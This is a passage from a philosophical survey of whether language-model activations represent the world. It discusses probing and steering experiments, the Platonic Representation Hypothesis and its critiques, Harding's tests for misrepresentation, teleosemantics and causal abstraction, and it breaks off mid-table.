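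A structural account requires the network to respond to the relations between activations, not just to individual activations. Williams finds some evidence of this in work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who studied how language models complete a prompt that gives France's capital and then asks for Poland's. In certain layers, the network added a particular vector to its activations. Before the addition the model was set to answer "Poland", and after it "Warsaw". When Merullo and colleagues added the same vector to the activations for other prompts, the model tended towards "Beijing" where it would have said "China", and towards "Mogadishu" where it would have said "Somalia". A single displacement in activation space thus seems to correspond to the relation between a country and its capital.

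The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only raised the capital in the model's ranking of possible next words without bringing it to the top. The result also does not show that the network itself compares two points and applies the difference to a third. Williams suggests that the network may find the difference between France and Paris and apply it to Poland, but says that this is speculation.

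More recent work has tested a richer relation, the order of items along a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for questions with the same answer to get one point per day, then fitted a smooth curve through the seven points. The curve was a loop with the days in order. They then replaced the model's activations with points along a path from one day to another. When the path followed the loop, the model's most probable answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on. A straight path made the probability jump between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes much of it went to words that weren't days.

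Months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages gave similar results. Distance along the fitted curve correlated with how much the model's answers differed at between 0.89 and 0.999, compared with 0.36 to 0.89 for straight-line distance. This is better evidence of causal sensitivity than the effect of adding one vector, because the output depends on where a point lies in the whole arrangement. The result is less surprising given that the activations came from layer 28 of a 32-layer model, where little processing remains before the answer. The experiment also compares activations with the model's own answers, so it does not show whether the loop corresponds to the days of the week or to the way people write about them.

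**Success relevance** is meant to exclude structural matches that don't help a system succeed at its task. A frog's brain might be sensitive to distances in its activation space, and these might match the distances between some asteroids, but the match plays no part in catching flies. Applying this test requires knowing the system's task, which is hard to identify for language models. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams thinks that a model's training determines which of these is its task, so that a model trained purely to predict text succeeds when its answer is probable, and one later tuned on human judgements of its answers succeeds when the answer is appropriate and true.

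The closest Williams found to a test of success relevance was *More than Correlation*, the study of location by Chen and colleagues mentioned earlier. They fitted probes for latitude and longitude to two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. For a prompt about Tokyo, for example, they shifted the activations towards or away from the values the probe associated with Tokyo's true coordinates, then asked the model to name the country. Moving the activations away from the correct values made the answers much worse, and moving them closer made the answers slightly better. The improvement is the more telling result, though small, because disturbing a network's activations can easily make it less accurate but rarely makes it more accurate.

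Williams has two reservations about Chen and colleagues' work. Both models learned only to predict text, so on this view their answers should have been scored on probability rather than truth. More importantly, Chen and colleagues tested only the correspondence with real geography and did not compare it with any rival correspondence.

### The world or the text

Li and colleagues warned that co-occurrence statistics in text already contain a rough map of the world, and they may contain a similar map of colours. The network might therefore exploit the match between its activations and the text, and the match with geography would be a side effect.

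The baselines in the colour study fit this explanation fairly well. Abdou and colleagues tested static fastText word vectors and got a τ of 0.23, almost exactly the same as for BERT. Simple tables of co-occurrence statistics did worse, at 0.11 to 0.17. Barenholtz's probes on static word vectors, described above, raise the same difficulty for places and dates.

Since then, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, have explained how the shapes arise. They start from the table of co-occurrence statistics. For words i and j, the entry is roughly

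log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. The entry is large if the words turn up together more often than chance would predict. Standard word-vector methods learn vectors whose inner products approximate this table.

In the table for the twelve months, the entry for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. March and April stand in about the same relation as August and September. Each row of the table is then a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. Tables with this symmetry have a well-known property: the main patterns of variation in them are waves. The strongest is usually the wave that goes through one cycle a year, which gives the month at position t the coordinates

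cos(2πt/12), sin(2πt/12)

These twelve points lie on a circle, in calendar order. Faster waves add ripples to it. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the n-th wave has a size of about

√( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

where σ says how slowly it falls off, in units of half a year. With σ = 1, the once-a-year wave is about twice as large as the twice-a-year wave, so a plot of the two strongest directions shows a clean circle. Historical years don't wrap around, and for them the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

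The theory also predicts that linear probes for coordinates will work, because a weighted sum of the waves can approximate a straight line running from west to east. For a two-dimensional map, the theoretical bound on the squared error falls roughly with the square root of the number of waves, so four times as many waves roughly halve the bound. Karkada and colleagues applied a version of this theory to the 48 contiguous US states. They calculated what the main patterns would be if the chance of two states appearing together depended only on the distance between their centres, and found much the same patterns in word vectors and in a language model. We would therefore expect a probe to recover a map of the United States even from a system that has learned little more than which names occur together.

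But another of their results complicates the rival explanation. When they removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from the Wikipedia table and recomputed the word vectors, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left May out of the plot because the word has other uses.) The order survived because hundreds of other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words restored the circle, while adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

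In the model that Karkada and colleagues propose, the time of year is a hidden variable that produces the whole pattern of co-occurrences by making each word more or less likely. So the text has a circular structure because the year does, and the network recovers something like the hidden variable even when the direct evidence is missing. This gives the structural reply some support but doesn't settle the matter, because matching the seasons and matching the statistics of seasonal words are practically the same thing in this case.

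Strictly, the theory applies only to word vectors, and language models do more than store associations. If a sentence makes clear that "May" is a month, the activations for "May" move towards its place on the circle of months as they pass through the layers. There is also some evidence that training takes models beyond simple counts. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on speech to children, with some tokens standing for things in the surroundings and others for the words spoken. The models learned to predict a word when the matching thing was present. Early in training, much of this effect came from how often the word and the thing had appeared together, but later improvements did not follow those counts. However, the things were themselves tokens in the data, so a sceptic can reply that the models had learned subtler statistics.

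### Pulling the two apart

Williams proposes an experiment to decide whether a network exploits a correspondence with real countries and capitals or one with word statistics. The experiment requires the two to differ somewhere, and they probably do, since "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with Canberra, its capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with Abuja. The researcher would pick a layer and adjust its activations in two separate ways, one making the arrangement of points match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and the other making it match the word statistics more closely. If the network relies on the correspondence with the world, then at some layer the first adjustment should improve its performance more than the second, and loosening that correspondence should do more harm than loosening the one with word statistics. For a model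 trained only on text, better performance would mean giving higher probability to words that are likely to come next. For a model tuned on human judgements, it would mean giving more true and appropriate answers.

A researcher could do the same with maps. London presumably appears near New York in print far more often than the distance between them would suggest. The researcher could move the two cities' activations farther apart, to match geography, or closer together, to match how often they appear together in print, and see which change helps the model with questions about flight times and which helps it with ordinary text.

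Nobody seems to have published such a comparison yet. It would also be hard to interpret, because "word statistics" can mean many things. Counts of neighbouring words favour Sydney, but after the phrase "the capital of Australia is", the most likely next word is surely "Canberra". The richer the statistics we allow, the more closely they follow the facts, until the two hypotheses differ only where most writers are mistaken or out of date. If the real capitals fit the activations better than simple counts did, that would rule out only a crude version of the rival explanation.

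### Agreement between models

A model trained only on images has no word statistics to learn. If it arranges things in the same way as a model trained only on text, the natural explanation is that both arrangements come from the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They conjecture that larger models trained on more varied tasks recover more of the reality behind their data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects, and the shadows in this analogy are images and sentences.

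To measure agreement, they gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten others with the closest activations in the vision model. For its caption, they found the ten closest captions in the language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the items:

score = average of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / 10

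Here N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the lists of neighbours of item i in the two models. Chance would give a score of about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. They assume that the world consists of separate events, and that pictures and sentences each record these events without losing or confusing any. Under these assumptions, certain training methods produce vectors whose inner products equal, up to a constant, the log co-occurrence measure given above. Since nothing is lost, the pictures and the sentences have the same statistics as the events, so a model trained on pictures and a model trained on sentences end up with the same structure.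 As an illustration, they derived colour similarities from how often colours occur together in photographs, and got roughly the same layout as from text and from CIELAB.

In this idealised world, the text has the same statistics as the world, so there is no need to choose between them. But real sentences and pictures lose information. Huh and colleagues admit that no description fully conveys a solar eclipse and that it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech. They suggest that models will agree only as far as their inputs share information, and they found that longer, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models.

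Some philosophers think the hypothesis is confused. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. This problem seems easy to fix, since Huh and colleagues can say that representations converge on an accurate model of the distribution. Landau and Keren raise the more serious objection that agreement between two models doesn't determine what either represents. Both models might organise pictures and captions by how often people photograph and write about the same things. Williams's requirement applies here too, because two networks could share a structure that neither uses.

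*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on measures of shared structure for reasons unrelated to that structure. Some measures compare all the similarities in one model with all those in the other, much as the colour study did. On these measures, even two sets of random activations agree to some extent, and the agreement grows with the number of units per layer. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

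Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, many times. They set the new zero at the score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), a widely used global measure, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed at about 0.85. Further analysis suggested that the models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

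Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection of possible neighbours to 15 million items, and the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many candidates, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. Agreement between two vision models stayed stable as the collection grew. Agreement between vision and language models also held up when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of a fixed number. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently.

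Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think that both critiques go too far. They attribute the fall in the nearest-neighbour score at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours span much shorter distances in a larger collection. They also found that correcting for chance can remove a real trend. The chance level of the best match among layers rises as activations spread over more dimensions. For one family of language models, subtracting that level changed a correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the correction did not reverse the global measure's trend. They leave open whether models are converging in their overall geometry.

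Shi and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement arises because each measure tests a different relation. If we stretch the distances in a model unevenly but keep them in the same order, every item keeps the same neighbours, but linear CKA can fall. Two models can therefore have the same structure by one standard and different structures by another, just as the three invented cities matched newspaper mentions under one relation and longitude under the other.

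## The view that representation needs use, function and the possibility of error

If a railway map shows two stations in the wrong order, we call it mistaken because it is a map of that line and travellers rely on it. Neither a good fit between activations and labels nor a match in structure explains what would make a network's activations mistaken in this way. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns each into a test on a language model. The activations must carry information about a property of the input (information), the network must use that information to perform its task (use), and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property (misrepresentation). Harding regards these conditions as building blocks that supporters of rival theories can develop in different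 ways, not as a full definition.

Harding defines a task as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The property has a fixed set of labels, such as "noun" and "verb", and the researcher knows the right label for each input.

### From conditions to interventions

Testing for information requires only a probe that does well on new inputs. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

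I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before we see the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss, the penalty for giving the right label a low probability, can't be smaller than the remaining uncertainty. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, so that H(Z) is one bit, and a probe's average loss is 0.2 bits. The activations then carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the part of speech.

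To test for use, a researcher makes the information harder to read and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. Harding calls this an *ablate* intervention. Nobody knows how the later layers read the information, if they read it at all, so she uses probes as stand-ins for them. The change must make every plausible probe for the property less certain. If some probes can still read the property, the later layers may be able to as well, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. The change must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged, because the same activations carry information about many things, and damaging that other information may make the output worse for unrelated reasons.

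Ablation also has to make the output worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, ablating that information should move both probabilities closer to 50%. A shift to 99% "was" might also be a worse prediction, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model uses that information.

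A *modify* intervention moves the probes' predictions towards a label the researcher chooses, again leaving other properties alone. When the chosen label is the true one, Harding calls this a *correct* intervention. If the network handles an input badly and a correct intervention improves the output in the expected way, the original activations misrepresented the property.

This test can show whether the network or the probe is wrong about city B, one of the three invented cities. City B lies at 18 degrees east, but the longitude map returns 15. Adding (0.2, −0.2) to city B's activations raises the map's estimate by three degrees without changing the estimate of newspaper mentions. Suppose the network's task is to give the time when the sun is highest in each city, which is four minutes earlier for each degree further east. If its answer was 12 minutes too late and the change corrects it,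 the activations misrepresented the longitude. If its answer was right before the change and is now 12 minutes too early, the probe was wrong.

### A sentence about waltzes

In one of Harding's hypothetical examples, the language model BERT has been further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes". Harding's framework specifies how to test this suggestion.

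The researcher picks a layer and fits several probes that tell nouns from verbs using the activations at each word. If the probes do well on new sentences, the layer carries information about parts of speech. The researcher then takes sentences that BERT classifies correctly and whose grammaticality depends on the distinction, such as "Her walks were long". Ablating the noun-verb information at "walks" should lower BERT's confidence that the sentence is grammatical. If the intervention also lowers BERT's confidence on sentences where the distinction can't matter, it has probably damaged something else.

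Suppose the probes give a 90% probability that "waltzes" is a verb. A correct intervention changes the activations so that the probes shift towards "noun", while the probes for other properties, including the part of speech of "danced", stay the same. If BERT rejected the sentence because it represented "waltzes" as a verb, it should now give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. If this probability rises from 20% to 70%, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, then the activations had misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. If the probability stays at 20%, the explanation is wrong, at least for that layer. BERT may have correctly represented "waltzes" as a noun and rejected the sentence because "danced" seldom takes an object.

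### Where current methods fall short

No experiment can meet these conditions exactly, because nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding treats the conditions as an ideal and judges existing methods by how close they come to meeting them.

*Iterative null space projection* resembles an ablate intervention. A researcher fits a linear probe, removes from the activations everything that probe relies on, and repeats with new probes until linear probes can no longer find the property. But nonlinear probes can still find it, so the later layers might too. The method also removes more than an ablate intervention needs to, which is only enough to make the probes less certain. It removes all the information linear probes could use, and this can damage any other property that shares part of the deleted space.

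*Gradient methods* approximate a correct intervention. They change the activations in small steps, each of which brings a probe's prediction closer to the true label. Researchers normally use a single probe and do nothing to protect other properties. Harding suggests minimising a combined quantity instead:

error of the probe for Z + Σ λ_Y × (change in the prediction of the probe for Y)

The sum runs over the other properties Y, and λ_Y says how much the researcher cares about keeping each one fixed.

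Interchange interventions need no probes. To change a word's part of speech, a researcher copies in activations from a sentence that differs only in that respect. Sentence pairs this closely matched are hard to find outside simple cases. The reasoning is also partly circular, because the copied activations can serve as a correction only if they represent their own sentence correctly, which is the kind of thing the test was meant to establish.

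Better tools may not resolve every case. If two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that no intervention can change one without the other, Harding thinks there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

The use condition has already influenced experiments. According to Williams and colleagues, early studies used probes to read from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and one study called this extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that the probes generalised poorly, and that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour appropriate to its content. Later researchers built new datasets and intervened on the activations to check whether they affected the model's answers.

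### Dogs, horses and poor light

Harding's test for misrepresentation works because the researcher already has the true labels and a measure of good output. A theory of content has to explain where these come from. In 1987 the philosopher Jerry Fodor showed why correlation can't supply them.

Landau and Keren illustrate his argument with a case much like that of the face in the electric socket. A brain state occurs when a person sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. If it occurs 100 times, for 95 dogs and 5 badly lit horses, the label "dog" is right 95% of the time, but the state correlates best with "dog or badly lit horse", which is right every time. Under the longer label, the person was never wrong. We can remove any other apparent error in the same way, by adding its cause to the content. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the label.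 The pattern of light reaching the eye and the image on the retina are also candidates for what the state represents, since they lie on the causal path from the dog to the brain.

The same problem affects probes. When a probe for "dog" is right 95% of the time, researchers usually blame the other 5% on the network or the probe, though a probe for "dog or badly lit horse" might do better on the same activations. Li and colleagues' demand for simple descriptions favours "dog". But the network's response to the horse doesn't seem to be a mistake just because "dog" is a simpler description for us.

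Harding's interventions don't by themselves settle whether activations represent "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". If the property is "dog or badly lit horse", the activations that a badly lit horse produces are already correct. If it is "dog", correcting the activations improves the output only if the measure of good output penalises treating the horse as a dog. The answer therefore depends on the task, which Harding deliberately stipulates to avoid the question of how a network's states come to be about the world at all.

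Fodor's own solution was the asymmetric dependency theory, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate it with a cleverly painted mule, which can trigger someone's concept of a zebra, but only because zebras trigger it. The link to zebras doesn't depend on the link to mules in the same way, so the concept is about zebras.

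### Functions and their history

Another influential reply, called teleosemantics, appeals to function. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, uses the heart as an example. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it stops, which is why we say a stopped heart is malfunctioning. Likewise, if a brain state has the function of indicating dogs, it malfunctions when it occurs in response to a horse.

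Functions need an explanation that doesn't rely on anyone's intentions. The philosopher Ruth Millikan finds one in natural selection. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, so pumping blood is their function. Those hearts also made a thumping noise, but making it isn't their function because the noise doesn't explain why hearts survived. Millikan also distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. Papineau explains in *Teleosemantics* (2016) that when one monkey calls and another responds, the behaviour of the second monkey, the consumer, determines what the call means. Roughly, the call is about the circumstance in which that behaviour would help the monkey survive. Fred Dretske put more weight on the information a state carries, and held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Nicholas Shea allows functions to come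 from evolution, from learning by feedback, and from whatever helps a single system to persist.

A state's history doesn't always settle what it represents. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in their surroundings are mostly flies. On Shea's account, as Williams presents it, the frog's task is to catch flies or something nutritious, because catching them sustained the habit. Karen Neander says that similar states in toads represent small, dark, moving objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* explain why it is hard to choose between such answers. Perhaps evolution favoured the frog's eye for its ability to locate black dots, which fed the frog because flies look like black dots. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake on Shea's account, but if its eye's function is to locate black dots, it has correctly located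 one.

### Swampman

If content depends on history, two identical systems can differ in content. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. This "Swampman" behaves just like a person, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped its states. On Millikan's theory, those states are about nothing. Many people find this hard to accept. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* expresses their intuition by adapting Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, rhetorically asking whether Swampman has eyes and hands and laughs when we tickle him.

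Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. But once Swampman has acted, learned from feedback and formed habits that work, its states acquire functions and can represent things. Landau and Keren find this answer useful for AI, because a language model has a training history but no evolutionary one. The answer won't satisfy everyone who shares the intuition that Swampman has thoughts from the start, since Shea still has to deny that its first glimpse of a dog gives it a thought about a dog.

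Suppose someone fills a network with random weights that happen to match those of Llama-2 exactly. Every probe and every intervention would give the same result on both networks. Harding's tests could not distinguish the networks given the same task, and both would contain the same world models on Li and colleagues' definition. But on a teleosemantic theory, only the trained network represents anything. If such a theory is right, inspecting a network's activations, however thoroughly, can't be enough to find out what they represent.

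### Truth or probable text

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière apply teleosemantics to language models. They hold that internal states refer to things in the world if they stand in the right causal and informational relations to those things and their selection history gives them the function of carrying that information. On their view, the model doesn't need senses or any other direct contact with the things.

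Williams asks what the training of a language model selects for. In the first stage, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights according to the probability it gave the token that actually came next. In Williams's example of Poland's unnoticed move to Kraków, suppose nine in ten writers still complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" and the rest write "Kraków". If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of p and "Kraków" the remainder, its average loss is

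−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when p is 0.9. A model that had learned of the move and gave "Warsaw" a probability of only 0.1 would be better informed but do much worse by the standard of its training, with a loss of about 2.08.

Many chatbots then go through a second stage of training. People compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training of the language model. The developers may ask people to judge how helpful, honest and harmless the answers are. False answers now tend to lose these comparisons because they are false, so truth helps to explain why the model answers as it does. Williams therefore thinks that giving true answers can become part of such a model's task.

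Human ratings bring back a version of Fodor's problem, because people reward answers they *believe* to be true. Raters who haven't heard about Kraków will keep preferring "Warsaw", so their choices fit "seems true to the raters" better than "true". Williams could reply that raters are usually right, and right because of the facts, so the facts still help explain the training, just as flies help explain why frogs snap at black dots. This reply is weakest on questions the raters can't check.

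Coelho Mollo and Millière also rely on human feedback, but don't treat it as essential. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that they accept that some models can refer to the world in limited domains without it.

### The world as a means to predicting text

Tracking the world may be useful even to a model whose only task is to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. Training on text could therefore select for internal states that track physical facts. According to teleosemantics, those states could represent the physical facts even though training rewards only text prediction, just as a frog's brain states can represent things other than offspring even though evolution rewards frogs for leaving offspring.

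Williams accepts the possibility. A model might first retrieve the actual capital of a country and then adjust its answer to imitate a writer who is bad at geography, or it might rely directly on which names appear together in text. We can't tell which mechanism it uses from the task of the whole system, so Williams leaves the question to the experiment described earlier.

Kraków is an awkward case for anyone who wants to combine this reply with Harding's test. Suppose the model does have an internal state that tracks Poland's capital, and the state still indicates Warsaw after the move. The state is wrong about Poland but helps the model predict what most people write. Changing it to Kraków would make most of the predictions worse, so Harding's test would find no misrepresentation if the task is text prediction. She grants that misrepresentation doesn't always harm performance, but her test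 can detect it only when it does.

A researcher could instead test the model on text by well-informed writers, such as officials in Polish ministries. If the model uses the state to track the real capital, correcting the state should improve its predictions for those writers. To predict everyone else, the model would need a separate record of what they believe. Finding both the improvement and the separate record would make it much more plausible that the model tracks the world to predict text, though a sceptic could still say that the state is about what well-informed people write.

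### A favourable survey

Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that language models represent the world. They check the models against five conditions drawn from different theories. Internal states must carry information about the world, affect the system's behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a selection process. They find strong evidence that language models satisfy all five, but leave open whether the models also have beliefs and desires.

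Goldstein and Levinstein draw much of their evidence from the Othello network. In the study they discuss, nonlinear probes identified the contents of the squares with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing the activations changed the predicted moves as expected. The researchers also left out of training all games that started with one particular opening move, a quarter of possible games, and the network did equally well on them. Goldstein and Levinstein also note that when Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku composes poetry, features for rhyming words become active before it writes the line that leads to them.

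The evidence on structure is weaker. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained only on text, examples that paired the names of reds with RGB values, the numbers that screens use to specify colours. It could then predict the right values for blues. This result concerns the model's answers and is little evidence of how its activations are arranged. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a study by Abdou and colleagues, which compared activations for colour words with CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception, but found only a weak match.

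They compare training with evolution, since training keeps weights that reduce prediction error just as evolution keeps traits that increase fitness. They don't think it matters to teleosemantics that mutations are random while training moves the weights in a chosen direction. The comparison makes it plausible that the weights have the function of reducing error. But we need a further argument to show that a particular activation has the function of tracking a particular thing in the world, and the physics textbook example only suggests how that argument might go.

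The survey also draws its evidence for different conditions from different systems, so it doesn't identify one internal state that meets all five. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge several negative results. For example, models that handle "A is B" may fail on "B is A", and the Othello network may choose its moves using thousands of narrow rules. Goldstein and Levinstein think systems can meet the conditions to different degrees. Even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them a little, and they argue that language models do so to a higher degree.

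### Shared errors

Landau and Keren rely on the same philosophical ideas when they argue, against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that agreement between models doesn't determine what they represent. If two models both place badly lit horses among the dogs, their agreement goes up, and the score doesn't distinguish this shared error from a shared success.

Landau and Keren think researchers can support the claim that models are coming to represent reality only if they identify which internal states carry content, what the rest of the network does with them, and how they contribute to success and failure at a task. They also question whether it makes sense to ask what a model represents apart from any particular task.

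Landau and Keren suggest that Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance shows that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. The connection seems loose, because the correction removes accidental agreement, and the resemblance between a horse in poor light and a dog is not accidental. Two models could both mistake the horse for a dog and still agree after any correction for chance. Landau and Keren's objection is also compatible with the more modest hypothesis that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data.

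### Reading content from a network's internals

Wentworth and Petersen see misrepresentation as an obstacle to interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do. They imagine a network that removes noise from pictures. When it receives a noisy picture of a cow at night, its activation vector for "horse" becomes active. A researcher who collects the inputs that activate this vector will find horses and the occasional dark cow, and may conclude that it represents a mixture of things, when it might represent horses and sometimes be wrong. Wentworth and Petersen argue that methods based on correlation can't distinguish these two possibilities, and that researchers taking a teleosemantic approach would have to examine what training optimised the vector to do. Wentworth isn't convinced that this is the right approach, but says it at least addresses the problem.

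Several readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that past selection may not determine whether the response is a malfunction. If none of a person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, evolution never discouraged the response, so the person may have a perfectly good detector of horses and night-time cows. This reader suggested calling the response a malfunction if selection or learning is going to eliminate it.

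Another reader located the error in prediction. Someone who mistakes the cow for a horse expects to see a horse when they shine a torch on it, and that expectation is wrong regardless of history. If they had thought brown fur and black-and-white spots equally likely, "horse or cow at night" might accurately describe what their state means.

Prediction works well as a standard for the picture-cleaning network. If the "horse" vector leads it to fill in a mane that isn't in the original photograph, comparing the two pictures reveals the error, and training penalises the same difference. Intervening to correct the vector should produce a better picture. Prediction, training history and Harding's test therefore agree. They are less helpful for a language model that writes "the earth is flat" because the preceding text makes that sentence likely. Petersen says that the model is doing well by its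 own standards, and compares the sentence to a false statement in Wikipedia, which misrepresents the world only through its readers.

A third reader pointed out that the researcher's tool may be at fault, or that later layers may correct the errors of an imperfect detector. A correct intervention could help here too, because it would make little difference if later layers were already correcting the mistake. Another reader doubted that interpretability needs an account of error at all. If a researcher knows that the vector responds to dark cows and that the network then treats them as horses, they can predict what the network will do without deciding what the vector represents.

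## The view that the right map is the one that explains and predicts

A complete list of the multiplications a neural network carries out does very little to explain why it gives the answers it does, so researchers need a simpler description. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that we should judge such descriptions by how well they help us explain and predict, and that claims about what activations represent depend on these descriptions. On this view, a researcher proposes a simple procedure that the network might be following, maps the network's activations to the steps of that procedure, and checks whether the procedure correctly predicts what happens when someone interferes with the network or gives it new inputs.

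### Causal abstraction

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its units, and a short computer program can be one too. Intervening on a causal model means overriding some of its rules, for example by holding a variable at 1 regardless of the other variables.

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models, here a network L and a simple model H. It needs two functions. The function τ takes the values of the network's units to values of the simple model's variables, and the function ω takes interventions on the network to interventions on the simple model. H abstracts L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

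τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

In other words, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simple model. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model also compares two routes, but both start from an actual state of the world. Here the simple model must also correctly predict what would happen if someone changed the activations partway through a run.

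### Same or different

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a test from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if the two objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. Two diamonds followed by two smiling faces get a "yes", and so do a diamond and a circle followed by a smile and a frown. Two diamonds followed by a smile and a frown get a "no". Humans and chimpanzees can pass the test, but pigeons have not shown that they can. Some researchers argued that the test requires reasoning with symbols, and that neural networks would fail to generalise on such tasks.

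The obvious procedure has three steps. Let A₁ to A₄ be the four objects, coded as 0 or 1:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

Two equality checks feed a third, and C = 1 means "yes". A small network with hand-picked weights does the same job. It takes four inputs x₁ to x₄ and computes a first layer of four activations:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
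h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first two inputs are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and if they differ, one of them is 1. The activations h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair. The next layer compares the pairs, and the output y combines the results:

g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
g₃ = h₁ + h₂, g₄ = h₃ + h₄
y = max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

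An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". (The paper prints the last two weights without their minus signs, which would make the network wrong whenever both pairs differ.)

The table shows two ordinary runs and an interchange intervention that combines them.

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | g₁ to g₄ | y | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, C = 0 |
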